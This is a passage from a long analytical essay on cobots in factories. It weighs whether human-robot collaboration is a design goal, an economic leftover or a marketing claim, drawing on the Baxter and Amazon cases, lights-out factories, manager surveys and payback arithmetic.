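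Suppose the pump company moves the gasket worker two metres beyond the arm's reach and sends the housings across on a short conveyor. The arm returns to its 30-second cycle, and output rises by two thirds compared with when the arm slowed down to work beside the worker. Next, the company gives the arm a rack of forty housings that the worker fills in advance, so neither has to wait for the other. Each step is sensible, even for a company that favours human-robot partnership. But the worker and the arm no longer share a task at the same fixture, and a second machine could load the conveyor just as easily as the worker does.

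There is some evidence against this view. Zanella and colleagues cite operational studies in which human-robot collaboration cut cycle times by up to 50%. However, those studies compared collaboration with people working alone, and a company deciding whether to move its worker two metres away needs to compare it with a robot working alone.

Separating robots from people also has drawbacks. Singh (2026), in *Cobots vs Industrial Robots*, points out that fences take up floor space and make a line harder to rearrange. Some products are also awkward to divide between a robot's area and a person's. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* examines fitting fasteners to an aircraft fuselage, where some fasteners are much harder to reach than others. A robot could fit the easy ones and a person the rest, but both have to work at the same fuselage.

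The latest sales figures are consistent with the idea that people and robots need to share space only in a minority of cases, though they hardly prove it. Singh puts cobot installations for 2025 at about 66,000, only about 2% more than the year before and fewer than the market's earlier growth suggested. Installations of all industrial robots grew by 11%.

### What still needs a person

If output favours separation and unattended running, something must explain why so many people still work on factory floors. In *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, a review of factories that run with nobody on the floor, Singh (2026) finds that the convincing successes are in high-volume work with little variety. A machining cell that makes one part for weeks can run unattended overnight, but changes in the product mix, or a single fixture that drifts out of tolerance, can stop it.

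Variable parts are difficult for a conventional robot because its program is a list of positions. The arm goes to a point and closes its gripper whether or not the part is there. Engineers therefore build fixtures that hold each part in exactly the right place, which removes much of the need to locate it by sight, as a person would.

Fixtures also fail with flexible materials. Six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, fully describe where a rigid pump cover is. A rubber gasket can sag, twist or stretch as the gripper lifts it, so even an exact measurement of its position a second earlier may not give its current shape. A worker feels the gasket slip and corrects it without thinking.

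Short production runs make automation costly. If it takes 80 working hours to build fixtures and program an arm for a batch that then runs for 40, preparation takes up two thirds of the total time. Unattended running adds the cost of spare sensors, automatic inspection, and chip and coolant removal. Singh says companies with predictable long-run demand recover these costs, but job shops, which make small batches to order, rarely do.

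Fault recovery may be the hardest of the four problems to eliminate, because it remains after the others are solved. An unattended factory needs systems that can predict breakdowns or handle them without human help. Many companies are trying "digital twins", computer models of a machine that use live data to forecast wear. Maintenance staff interviewed in research that Singh reviews described mostly pilot projects. Many of the systems could not act on the machine and only displayed a warning, which someone had to be on duty to read.

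### Which limits have moved

Universal Robots launched Gen 7, its newest generation of cobots, in September 2026. According to the company's description in AZoRobotics' *Universal Robots Launches Gen 7 at IMTS 2026* (2026), the main change is to the tool flange, the plate at the end of the arm where the gripper or screwdriver attaches. The flange now carries the data and power that cameras and sensors need for AI models to run in real time. The company lists vision-guided picking, inspection, screwdriving and welding among the uses.

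Voss (2026), in *Cobot Deployment Cut From Weeks to Hours With Gen 7*, reports that built-in 3D vision from Inbolt removes the need for fixtures and cuts set-up from weeks to hours. This figure comes from a supplier and will not hold for every job. But if the 80 hours of preparation above fell to four, preparation would take up 9% of the equipment's time instead of 67%, and automating many short runs would start to make sense.

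Brooks (2026), in *Cobots Growing More Collaborative, Gaining Intelligence*, describes AI in the control box, the handheld programming unit and the flange. An arm that finds its own parts with a camera can work better with people, but it also needs them less, because the camera replaces the person who used to place each part squarely in front of it.

A larger change is that robots can now learn movements instead of following programmed ones. In imitation learning, a person guides the arm through a task many times while the robot records camera images, positions and forces. Engineers then use the recordings to train a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and worded instructions into arm movements. Because the robot responds to what is in view, a part that is slightly out of place need not stop the work.

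Universal Robots and the data company Scale AI have built such a training system, which Tech Briefs illustrates with smartphone packing. The same article shows two Universal Robots UR12e arms doing intricate handling work by themselves using GEN-1, a learned model from Generalist. As in lead-through teaching, a person first guides the robot by hand, but the two methods differ in how much variation the robot can handle afterward.

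Humanoid robots from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi completed a full eight-hour shift sorting parts at the company's electric car factory, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). Their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July. Their model was trained on 100,000 hours of data from real robots.

A robot that succeeds 98% of the time still needs someone to deal with the other 2% of attempts. At an assumed pace of one part per minute, a robot would make 480 attempts in a shift. In March it would have failed 47 times, or about once every ten minutes, and almost needed its own attendant. By July it would have failed about ten times, or once every 50 minutes, so one person could look after five robots and be called about every ten minutes. Learned control has therefore reduced the number of people per robot, but not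 to zero, and those who remain are attendants.

Progress on the four obstacles has therefore been uneven. Cameras have helped most with parts in variable positions and with set-up time. Learned control now lets robots handle some flexible materials, including the T-shirts that Toyota's Eley learned to fold. Published evidence suggests that recovery from faults without human help has improved least.

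### Factories said to run without people

In October 2026 the Indian industrialist Harsh Goenka praised Xiaomi's phone factory in the Changping district of Beijing for having "no workers on the shop floor". According to *‘So much to learn from China!’* (2026), Xiaomi claims only that the factory runs around the clock without human *production* workers on the floor. That wording leaves room for technicians who repair the machines, engineers who adjust the process and people who bring in components. Goenka wrote that AI "helps repair" the machines, which suggests that people also do some of the repairs. At full capacity the factory can make a phone every second, the kind of high-volume work that suits automation best. At Xiaomi's car factory, meanwhile, humanoid robots are still learning to sort parts.

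武 and 洪 visited the Shenyang machine-tool workshop at ten at night and saw almost nobody. Driverless carts brought workpieces to more than ten large machining centres, and robot arms loaded them. At least one person still works there, the head of the lathe section, whom they quote. The factory's AI system also monitors key areas for open flames and smoking, so people evidently come through often enough for the company to worry about it. The line probably runs its normal cycle without anyone, at least at night, and people set it up, supervise and maintain it at other times.

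The same report describes an ore-processing plant owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Robots inspect and clean around two large ball mills, the rotating drums that grind the ore, and staff control the whole process from a centre two kilometres away. If the plant needs their decisions to keep running, they are more firmly in the loop than a worker who only sits beside a cobot. Grinding ore is also much easier to run remotely than assembly, because it is a continuous flow of one material.

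A fourth example is harder to assess. Xinhua's *Inside Xi'an's Smart "Lights-Out" Car Factory* (2026) says that AI and robotics power a 24-hour factory at the carmaker Geely, with a capacity of up to 300,000 cars a year, but it does not say how many people work there. Nor do 武 and 洪 give a headcount for Shenyang or Ansteel. These reports therefore do not show how many workers each factory needs per car, machine tool or tonne of ore, which would be a much better measure than whether the lights are off. The count of zero workers applies only to one kind of worker in one area at certain hours.

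These factories meet, or come close to meeting, a reasonable definition of full automation, which allows for maintenance. They support the view that the normal production cycle can run without people when the product is uniform enough. The remaining people work in control rooms, repair and supply.

### Who decides what is feasible

Defenders of human-centred production can reasonably reply that what counts as impractical in a given year depends on what companies and governments paid to develop earlier. If most of the money goes into machines that work without people, those machines will improve fastest, and keeping people will look increasingly like a sacrifice.

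In January 2026, China's industry ministry and other departments issued a plan to speed up the use of AI in manufacturing. 武 and 洪 report that the country has built more than 56,000 basic "smart factories", over 9,000 advanced ones and about 500 of a still higher grade. A smart factory may still employ people, but the official grades show managers what sort of progress the state wants.

Public money can also move the limits in the other direction. The European Union's research programme helped to pay for the work of Zanella and colleagues, which shows how much crude assumptions about where people are slow cobots down. If someone developed cheap, certified sensors that could tell a free hand from a trapped one, a robot arm could work much faster beside a person, and the company would have less reason to move that person away. Physics and pain thresholds determine the 0.13 m/s in the pump housing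 example, but whether a factory has to apply it everywhere depends on the sensors it can buy.

The reply has limits, because ambition and money do not guarantee that automation will work. Engineers were already pursuing unattended factories in the 1980s, and Singh attributes the decades of delay that followed to high costs and immature sensors. Tesla had a strong incentive to automate Model 3 production and still had to bring people back. For a factory manager who must choose from the equipment available this year, economic necessity accurately describes why the gasket worker stays, even if research budgets set years earlier helped create that necessity.

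## The criticism that cobot marketing overstates the human role

Some critics accept that cobots can be safe and useful, but object that the language of collaboration leads people to expect help, skilled work and job security that nobody has committed to provide. The gasket worker in the pump housing example may keep the job only until someone builds a better gripper. If so, a supplier who calls that worker the robot's partner leaves out something the worker would want to know. These critics think suppliers and employers routinely leave out such information.

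### Three claims on one sales page

Universal Robots' *5 Collaborative Robots Myths Debunked*, an undated page with market figures from 2017, makes the usual claims about safety, ease of use and partnership. The company says that people can work in tandem with its arms without cages, "subject to assessment", and that the testing firm TÜV Nord has certified 17 safety functions. It describes a Californian manufacturer that took 45 minutes to set up an arm and program it for simple tasks. It also lists "robots replace jobs" among the myths, saying that cobots take over strenuous and repetitive tasks so that workers can move to better roles, and that production rises by 50% "without job losses".

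Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. An arm may be safe beside the gasket worker but take two months to program. Another may be running within hours but replace the worker within the year. A large fenced robot that takes a specialist weeks to install may leave everyone at the plant with better work. A safety certificate is therefore not evidence about jobs, although a buyer who has just read about one may find the next promise easier to believe.

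The safety claim has the best support, provided the buyer does the required assessment and includes the tool and the part as well as the arm. The claim about ease holds for some jobs, but other suppliers are more cautious. In 2019 two robotics experts at Mitsubishi Electric warned buyers not to expect a cobot to start working as soon as it reaches the factory floor. They said that badly planned cobots end up unused.

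The partnership claim is the weakest. None of the five customer stories Universal Robots tells describes a person and an arm working on the same part. Its example of a company that relies on working closely with cobots is the Norwegian meat producer Nortura, where an arm stacks boxes on pallets. Nortura's gain was the floor space that a cage would have taken up. Dynamic Group, an injection moulder in Minnesota that had trouble finding workers, gave three robots tasks that a person would normally have done.

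The promise that cobots won't eliminate jobs is also hard to reconcile with the promise that they quickly pay for themselves. Universal Robots says that a cobot can do so in six to eight months. At the 2025 North American average of about $33,000 per cobot, payback in seven months requires a gain of about $4,700 a month, roughly what a full-time worker on $27 an hour earns. A company can make that gain without dismissing anyone if it sells more. But a 50% rise in output with the same staff requires customers for the extra 50%, and a company whose sales stay flat could make its usual quantity with a third fewer people. Trelleborg Sealing Solutions in Denmark went from no robots to 42 in two years and hired 50 people, so it evidently found the customers. Whether a company can adopt cobots "without job losses" therefore depends on its sales, which the cobot's maker does not control.

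### Sorell's argument about a double harm

The philosopher Tom Sorell set out the criticism in 2022, starting with the word "collaboration". In a narrow sense, collaboration is just an efficient division of labour, in which the robot and the person each do what they are better at. Cobots normally collaborate only in this sense. In the ordinary sense, people who collaborate share a goal and coordinate their actions to reach it. Sorell imagines three people carrying a large piece of furniture up a steep, narrow staircase. Each keeps track of the others' grip, position and strain, and they talk as they go. Unlike a cobot, they can also disagree or lose interest.

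The ambiguity is harmless until somebody relies on the wrong sense. Sorell describes a promise managers often make to staff, that a cobot will assist them, protect them from injury and make their jobs more interesting and responsible. Workers who believe this have a good reason to help install it.

Workers who help program a cobot transfer their skill to it. Experienced workers often cannot explain what their hands do, so programmers have to watch them, question them or, as happened with glass grinding at one Danish company, learn the job from them. Once the arm can reproduce the movement, the company needs those workers less.

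If the company then dismisses that worker, the worker has not only lost a job but has also been misled by a false assurance into helping bring that about. Sorell applies the same reasoning to workers who keep their jobs. A company also deceives a welder if it promises more skilled work and then has the welder fill a robot's trays and watch for faults. Sorell does not dismiss the value of the wage, but thinks it would be better to keep some of the older skill in use.

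Sorell describes a moral risk and does not claim that every cobot project ends this way. In an aerospace welding project he discusses, apparently no welder became redundant. He asks only that the company tell workers, before they help automate their own tasks, that the project may make their skills superfluous, and that it treat participants as volunteers.

### Baxter, the apprentice

Sorell's main example of misleading marketing is Baxter, a robot from the Boston company Rethink Robotics. Its co-founder Rodney Brooks had headed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and helped start the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Baxter went on sale in 2012. It had two arms and a screen showing an animated face, which could look confused, and it cost about $30,000. A worker taught it a task by moving its arms through the motions by hand and pressing a button. In 2013 its developers said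 that it was as easy to train as a child and that users thought of it as a "tireless apprentice". They also said a buyer could unpack it, train it and have it running in under an hour.

Sorell objects that an apprentice learns from a master and defers to them, so calling the robot an apprentice raises the worker's status even though teaching it undermines that status. Most robots need a programmer to work out the movement and code it, whereas Baxter recorded the movement directly as the worker guided its arms.

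Calling a cobot an apprentice is defensible because it gives workers some warning that they could be replaced, since apprentices learn the trade and some eventually take over the master's job. But a workshop spends years training an apprentice and ends up with one more skilled person to pay, while a company can copy a movement that a worker teaches one robot to any number of identical robots.

A worker could also teach Baxter only a limited amount this way. Much of a skill lies in knowing what to do when a part is bent, slippery or in the wrong place, and moving the robot's arm through one good example conveys little of that. Brooks argued that Baxter did not threaten people's jobs, because it could not do tasks that depend on sensing tension, such as small assembly. This is a fair defence of a robot with limited abilities, but it stops applying when those abilities improve.

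Baxter's joints limited it further. In a conventional arm, a motor and gearbox turn the joint directly, but in Baxter's they turned a spring, which then turned the joint. ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics* explains that the spring absorbed some of the shock if the arm hit somebody, and that the robot could calculate the force from how far the spring had deformed. The springs also made up for irregularities in cheaper gearboxes.

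The drawback is easy to calculate for an arm stretched out horizontally. A part of mass m at a distance L from the shoulder exerts a turning force of mgL on the joint, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the spring has a stiffness κ, it twists by an angle of mgL/κ, and the gripper drops by about

mgL²/κ

A one-kilogram part held at the end of a 0.8-metre arm with an assumed spring stiffness of 800 newton-metres per radian would make the gripper sag by almost 8 millimetres, before counting the weight of the arm itself. That is enough for a screwdriver to miss its hole. A spring twice as stiff would halve the sag, but it would also give way less in a collision. Software can correct a steady sag because the robot measures the twist, but stopping the arm from swaying after a quick movement is much harder. Ilian Bonev, an engineering professor and rival manufacturer, told The Robot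 Report that Rethink had probably spent too much effort trying to fix hardware problems with software.

Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload machine tools. They could work alongside people, but they missed their marks, and staff spent a lot of time finding out why. The company later sold them. A dozen former distributors and integrators told The Robot Report that Rethink's robots were not precise and did not perform as advertised in industry. One distributor, Numatic Engineering, failed to sell a single Rethink robot in its first year, then switched to Universal Robots and sold 18 arms in the next first year. ("Apprentices" did better in universities, where Baxter became a common research platform.)

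In a 2012 talk that ASME describes, Brooks told engineers that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work, and that he did not know whether buyers could be persuaded to care instead about a robot that was quick and safe to teach. Most were not persuaded, and Paul Maeder, one of Rethink's investors, concluded that manufacturers seldom rearrange their lines and so have little use for a robot that learns new tasks quickly. They wanted a cheap, fast arm that returned to exactly the same place every time.

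Rethink closed on 3 October 2018, after raising about $150 million and losing a buyer at the last minute. It laid off 91 people, according to Manufacturing AUTOMATION's *Rethink Robotics closes its doors* (2018). A German group bought its technology, and a later owner relaunched the brand in 2024 with different robots. Demaitre (2025), in *Rethink Robotics shuts down — again*, reports that those robots were not ready for release and that the company closed again in 2025.

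Baxter was safe and easy to teach, but not easy to use profitably. Its marketing most clearly misled buyers, since the accounts of its failure mention no worker who lost a job to the robot. Sorell gives Universal Robots some credit for never presenting its arms as friends or apprentices. Yet promising that a plain arm will cause no job losses may mislead workers more than giving a robot a smiling face does.

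His point about skill has become more convincing since he made it. Robots that learn from hundreds of demonstrations, like the one Toyota's workers are due to train, can learn some of the corrections a person makes as well as the path of the movement. The better a robot learns these corrections, the more skill a worker gives away by teaching it.

### What the Amazon documents add

Amazon develops robots for its own warehouses, so the audience for its claims is staff and the public more than buyers. Its chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, has long described these machines as collaborative. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents that described the company's plans differently.

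According to the documents, Amazon's robotics team wanted to automate 75% of operations. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the company aimed to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and save about 30 cents on each item. GeekWire reports that it could avoid more than 600,000 hires by 2033, even as sales grew.

The documents also dealt with vocabulary, though accounts of the Times report differ on this point. GeekWire says the documents advised employees to avoid "automation" and "A.I." and to use terms such as "advanced technology" and "cobots" instead. Gizmodo says only that Amazon contemplated this, along with taking part in parades and toy drives to improve its image. Gizmodo's weaker version is safer to rely on. It still shows that somebody at Amazon thought "cobot" would make automation sound better, which would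 make little sense if the public heard the word as a technical term.

Amazon replied that the papers were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. In CE Report's *Amazon responds to misleading job loss claims*, spokesperson Kelly Nantel adds that they appear to reflect just one team's perspective, and that thousands of documents of varying accuracy circulate in the company at any time. That is plausible for a company of Amazon's size, but the team was the one building the robots. Karen Weise, who reported the story for the Times, also said in WFAE's *Amazon wants to use robots to avoid adding over 500,000 new jobs* (2025) that some of the documents were presentations to the board.

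Nantel also stressed that the 600,000 figure concerned future hiring, not the replacement of existing staff. Critics have sometimes blurred this distinction. In a letter to Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, US senator Sanders (2025) asked what severance and health benefits the company would give the hundreds of thousands of workers it would replace. People Amazon never hires do not receive severance. They also have not taught a robot anything, so Sorell's double harm does not apply to them.

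Brady's public statements may be consistent with the documents. In *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question*, Del Rey (2025) describes asking Brady whether a warehouse with 1,000 employees might have fewer as the robots improved. "Not less," Brady replied, saying that more robots would mean more orders, more exceptions for people to handle and more machines to maintain. If robots halve the labour needed for each item, the warehouse will still employ 1,000 people as long as it ships twice as many items. Amazon planned to sell twice as many products by 2033.

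Brady said that Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, had added about 2,500 jobs. According to the documents, automation had let Amazon employ about 25% fewer people there than it would otherwise have needed, and the company expected the reduction to reach roughly half. Brady was comparing Shreveport with having no warehouse, while the documents compared it with an older warehouse handling the same volume. Workers need the second comparison to decide whether to trust the word "cobot", but Amazon did not volunteer it.

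Weise found large parts of Shreveport almost empty of people. Many people still worked in other areas, doing tasks that robots could not yet do efficiently or consistently. Their presence fits the economic view better than it fits Brady's. At another highly automated site, in Tracy, California, Amazon still needs people, but their jobs have shifted towards monitoring, maintenance and troubleshooting, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv*.

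### Augmentation-washing

In *How Augmentation-Washing Hides Labor Automation*, Fox and Shorey (2025), two researchers who study technology and work, argue that a company may use the language of empowerment and shared control to hide what automation does to workers. They model the term "augmentation-washing" on greenwashing, in which a company uses friendly branding to hide environmental damage. The first cobots left the worker in charge of the movement, but in many systems now called cobots, people stand by to clear jams, guide fragile machinery and step in when it fails.

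Fox and Shorey point out that the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider noticed the same thing in 1960, when he wrote that in some mechanised systems "the men who remain are there more to help than to be helped." They think the language of augmentation is a deliberate misdirection, since people are assisting the machine.

The description of the work seems right for many attendants, but Fox and Shorey do not say how common such jobs are among cobot installations. Their claim about intent relies heavily on Amazon, and they go beyond the evidence in saying that the company "has swapped" the word "robot" for "cobot". The day after the Times story appeared, Amazon published *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). If Amazon had a policy against mentioning robots and AI, it did not apply it to that headline.

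The announcement does fit the broader charge. It describes the two systems as ones that "work alongside" employees. Blue Jay was a set of coordinated robotic arms that picked, stowed and consolidated packages. At the launch, Brady told front-line staff that these systems were real tools built for them, not experiments. Amazon stopped using Blue Jay within about four months, though it says the underlying technology will continue to support employees.

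Fox and Shorey propose that companies should be able to use the label "cobot" only for technology with measurable benefits to workers, such as a slower pace, more autonomy, better safety or more meaningful activity. This would make the label informative. But the same arm may slow the pace in one factory and raise it in another, so a manufacturer could not honestly apply the label to the arm itself. The committee that wrote the safety standard faced the same problem and abandoned the term.

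Marketing can also understate the human role. Riek and Irani (2025), in *The Future Is Rosie?*, count "augmenting rather than automating" among five myths about automation, but they also criticise "fauxtomation", in which people behind the scenes control supposedly advanced robots or follow them around to fix them. A company may call such a system autonomous to impress investors, which leaves these workers out, or collaborative to reassure staff, which makes their role sound better than it is.

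### Deception without a lie

Lying means saying something one believes to be false, and no public evidence shows that Universal Robots or Rethink did this. Brooks seems to have believed in Baxter enough to build a company around it, and a sales team that has seen Trelleborg hire 50 people may sincerely think that cobots create jobs.

Universal Robots says that no machine will ever replace human dexterity. Nobody had evidence that this would always be true, and two of the company's own arms have since done intricate handling work without a person. A buyer who repeats the claim to worried staff may mislead them by sounding sure of it, even if everyone involved is sincere.

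Sorell's word "deception" does not fit every case that worries him. Suppose the manager of the pump factory sincerely promises the gasket worker that nobody will lose a job to the new arm. Two years later a better gripper comes out, sales are poor, and the manager's successor removes the job. The first manager deceived nobody, but the worker taught the arm because of that promise and has lost as much as someone whose manager lied.

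The objection therefore weakens the accusation more than it weakens the worker's claim. The company received something valuable in return for its assurance, so it should bear some of the loss if the assurance fails. It can do this by putting the promise in a contract, and managers should not make promises to workers that they would refuse to put in one. Fox and Shorey describe agreements negotiated by the Transport Workers Union that bar employers from laying off bus operators and mechanics, or cutting their pay, because of new technology.

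### Whether "collaborative" is only a safety term

A maker could reply that "collaborative" has a technical meaning and that critics are reading too much into it. Amazon's mobile robot Proteus supports this reply. In 2022, Amazon called it "smart, safe, and collaborative" because it could move among people while carrying carts (Fortune, 2022). It projected a green beam ahead of itself and waited if someone stepped into the beam. Dent (2026) describes the latest version as fully autonomous. The two descriptions are consistent if "collaborative" means only that the robot can share a floor with people.

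This defence works for a data sheet, where an engineer will read the word next to force limits and stopping times, but not for a speech about the future of jobs. Fox and Shorey quote a Wall Street Journal definition from 1 January 2000 of a cobot as a robot that helps workers instead of replacing them. Readers had learned this social meaning long before most of them could have heard of a safety standard. Universal Robots uses both meanings on the same page, citing the standard in one answer and promising better roles for workers in another.

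### What the makers say about jobs

Brady's own defence, which he gave to GeekWire, is that robots should remove the "menial, mundane, and repetitive" tasks and amplify people's reasoning, judgment and common sense. This defence does not depend on a technical definition. He dismissed the idea of a warehouse without people, saying that 100% automation does not exist, and called forecasts for the next decade speculation. He said that over the previous ten years Amazon had invested in robots and also created hundreds of thousands of jobs.

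That record deserves some weight, and it is better than most critics of automation would have predicted. It does not show that the robots created the jobs, because Amazon's sales grew enormously in the same period. The documents describe plans to keep sales growing while ending most of the growth in staff, so the past ten years may be a poor guide to future hiring.

Del Rey makes a better argument in the makers' favour, that warehouse work can be punishing and a future with fewer such jobs might be an improvement if robots take over the worst of it, at least for people who can find other work. A supplier who believes this can respectably tell customers, "This arm will do a job your staff hate, and you will need fewer people for it." Universal Robots comes close to that pitch when it describes Dynamic Group's trouble finding workers.

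Makers can also say that they only sell the arm. The buyer decides how many people to employ and what to tell them, and may break a promise that the maker never heard. This is a good answer for a company that advertises payload, speed and price, but a much weaker one for a company that advertises "without job losses". Managers will repeat that line to their staff, and it helps sell the robot partly because it reassures them.

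A cobot maker could support its claims about the human role with better figures. For each customer story, it could report how many people did the task before the cobot arrived, how many do it now for the same output, and where the others went. Universal Robots reports that Trelleborg hired 50 people, but not what happened to the workers whose tasks the 42 robots took over.

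## Why companies buy cobots: technical, economic and ethical reasons

The three views of the human role lead to different predictions about why companies buy cobots. If companies keep people involved by design, buyers should want a robot that works with a person and expect the pair to do better than either alone. Some should accept a lower return to make a job healthier or more skilled. If people remain only where full automation is impractical or too costly, buyers should care mostly about cost, quality and output, and see a cobot as a cheap way to automate one more task. If the partnership is mainly a marketing claim, promises of easy collaboration should attract buyers and then disappoint them, and managers should talk about helping workers more often to their staff than to whoever approves the budget.

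### The reasons companies give in surveys

Official statistics cover robots of all kinds, so they are only indirect evidence about cobots. According to Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, EU companies' most important reason for using robots in 2022 was high precision, followed by safety at work. The order was the same in Spain, where the statistics office, INE, found that 57% of companies using robots named precision or consistent quality, 53% safety, 41% a wider range of products or services, 24% high labour costs, 15% difficulty in recruiting staff and 9% taxes or other government incentives. These shares add up to 199%, so companies gave about two reasons on average.

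The companies in those Spanish figures had fewer than two robots each on average. In INE figures for companies with at least ten employees, which averaged about seven robots each, 37% named labour costs as a reason, rising to 45% among companies with 250 or more employees. Labour costs were a more common reason in Lithuania, where 4.8% of companies used robots at the beginning of 2022, according to Statistics Lithuania's *Digital Economy and Society in Lithuania* (2022). Precision was a reason for 3.9% of all companies, or about 80% of robot users, and high labour costs were a reason for 3%, or just over 60% of robot users.

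The reasons companies give for buying cobots are hard to interpret. Precision can be an economic reason as well as a technical one, because making fewer defective parts saves money. Safety can be an ethical reason to automate without being a reason to keep a person in the job, since a company can also make a job safer by giving it entirely to a machine.

Universal Robots (2024) surveyed manufacturers across Europe and North America about new technologies in general, including AI. *This is what they told us* reports that 54% adopted them to improve quality, 50% to raise productivity, 49% to improve accuracy and 30% to create better working conditions. The company illustrates the last figure with its own example of cobots that lift heavy boxes onto pallets, but the question was not specifically about cobots.

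Other surveys cover costs more than the reasons for buying. In a survey of car manufacturers and their suppliers by the robot maker ABB, 33% called cost control their top priority for the next 12 months, and 30% named labour shortages and rising wages among their biggest challenges. In a 2026 Keypoint Intelligence survey reported by WhatTheyThink, printing companies most often attributed delays in buying robots to tight budgets, the high initial cost and doubts about the return. About a third of British respondents to a European survey named the initial investment as a barrier, according to Industrial News' *European workers embrace automation as cobot optimism rises*. None of these surveys ranks the reasons for buying a cobot rather than another robot, so interviews are better evidence on that question.

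### What managers say at greater length

Curzi, Callari and Lohse (2026), in *Middle managers' agency in shaping socially disruptive technologies*, interviewed 26 middle managers at European manufacturers that had recently introduced cobots or were considering them. An innovation manager at a car company said that cobots were appealing, though "not necessarily for their collaborative aspect". The company had struggled to automate small, highly varied handling jobs, and cobots could do this much more cheaply than earlier robots. Another manager described senior leaders who wanted to raise productivity and cut labour costs.

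For *Realising human-robot collaboration in manufacturing?*, Callari, Curzi and Lohse interviewed 39 people in 2024, including engineers, cobot makers, researchers, a safety inspector and a trade union official. Companies typically began with what the study calls a "remove-replace" strategy, giving the robot a simple task that a person already did. Some interviewees said that most of their early business cases had failed and that they had decided not to install a cobot. In aerospace, for example, cobots were small compared with the parts and often not accurate enough.

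These two studies should not count as independent evidence. They have the same three authors, and both quote a nearly identical account of a company that spent tens of millions and had only one working installation four years later. At least some of the interviews probably overlap.

Smaller companies have similar aims but less room for error. Schnell and Holm, in *Challenges for Manufacturing SMEs*, interviewed eight managers, engineers and operators at five small and medium-sized manufacturers in western Sweden. Most named performance as the cobot's main benefit, because it could save time and always gave the same result. Performance was also their main difficulty, since they had to make a profit on small volumes with an arm that slowed down when people came near. One company returned its new cobot during the study. It was so slow that operators had to do the same task alongside it to finish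 on time.

Some buyers consider more than output. In *From Knowledge to Confirmation*, Jennes, Cricchio and Di Minin (2026) followed adoption at ten companies and found three early motives, which they call operational excellence, workforce enhancement and strategic value. Difficulties arose with all three during implementation. A company may therefore genuinely intend to help workers when it decides to buy cobots, but that aim may change by the time they are installed.

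### How far to trust the stated reasons

People tend to choose reasons that suit their listener, and preventing back strain is a pleasant reason to give an interviewer for buying a robot. The managers in the study by Curzi and colleagues were open about this. "We have to be quite careful how we market this technology", said one at a chemical company, who told staff it would enhance their jobs instead of replacing them. This fits fairly well with what critics of cobot marketing predict.

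Managers may also exaggerate the economic motive in written proposals, because even one who wants to protect workers from strain has to persuade a board that asks for savings. The same manager could honestly describe one robot to the union as a health measure and to the board as an investment.

A better test is whether a company gives something up for its stated reason. Another quotation from the chemical company describes a purchase that comes close to passing this test. The company was installing drilling robots because decades of drilling overhead damage people's shoulders and backs, although the robots would not be faster than a person. The manager added that the benefit was very difficult to quantify in the business case. Because the company could not have bought the robots for speed, health seems to have been the real reason.

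In other cases, health and output are both reasons to buy a robot. An engineer told Callari and colleagues that the company's first robot was mainly a health and safety measure. Workers had been dipping units into molten solder by hand, and were under pressure to do it consistently. The robot solved the problem by replacing the operator in this task. That justified buying the robot but gave the company no reason to keep a person working beside it.

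### A payback calculation

Companies often judge a purchase by its payback time, the number of years before the savings cover the price. In an illustrative case, a complete cobot cell costs €80,000 to buy and €5,000 a year to run, and the job it affects costs the company €45,000 a year. The purchase price is well above that of the arm alone because it includes the gripper, sensors, installation and safety assessment. Callari and colleagues found that companies worried more about these additional costs than about the price of the robot.

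If C is the price of the cell, r its yearly running cost, W the yearly cost of the job and s the share of the job that the company saves, then

payback time = C / (sW − r)

If the cell frees all of a worker's hours, the company saves a net €40,000 a year and recovers its investment in two years. If it frees 40% of the hours, the gross saving is €18,000, the net saving is €13,000 and payback takes about 6.2 years. If it frees less than 11%, the saving does not cover the running costs. A company that insists on payback within three years would need to free about 70% of the hours.

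At these prices, the arm would have to do three people's work to pay for itself in the six to eight months that Universal Robots advertises. Replacing one worker on each of three shifts would save €135,000 a year before running costs and recover the arm's cost in a little over seven months.

Wages and volumes matter just as much. If the job cost €20,000 a year instead of €45,000, the cell would take more than five years to pay back if it saved all of that labour, and almost 27 if it saved 40%. A professor of automation told Callari and colleagues that companies with cheap, flexible labour may have little incentive to improve their processes. Small orders also lengthen payback. If a Swedish job shop had enough work to keep the cell busy for only a third of the year, it would save €15,000 a year in labour, and payback would take eight years even if the arm did the whole job whenever it ran.

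### Why part of a job is hard to save

The 6.2-year figure assumes that the company gets full value from the hours the cobot frees. If the worker waits while the arm moves, the company still pays €45,000 for the job, plus €5,000 to run the cell, and never recovers its investment.

Freed time has value if the company uses it to avoid overtime, make more products that it can sell or fill a vacancy elsewhere. One manager interviewed by Curzi and colleagues described a cobot that would take over some tasks so that the worker could move between stations instead of staying at one all day. But the time must come in blocks long enough to use. If a cobot frees 40 per cent of a 30-second cycle, the worker gets 12 seconds at a time, which is barely enough to walk to the next bench. The same share of an eight-hour shift, freed in one block, is more than three hours, enough to inspect a batch or learn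 to program the arm.

A company can solve this by giving one person several machines to run. Three such cells free up 120% of one person's working time, so two people can do the work of three. If the company saves one full post and has no use for the remaining 20%, its €240,000 investment yields €30,000 a year after running costs. Payback takes eight years, which a board is unlikely to find attractive.

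The company may prefer to automate the rest of the job. Suppose a better gripper and camera cost another €60,000 and allow the arm to work without the person. The cell now costs €140,000, 75% more than before, but it saves the whole €45,000 annual wage. Assuming the same running costs, it pays back in 3.5 years instead of 6.2, and the original cell would never pay back if the worker's freed time went unused. Much of the possible saving remains theoretical until the company automates the last few tasks and no longer has to pay the wage.

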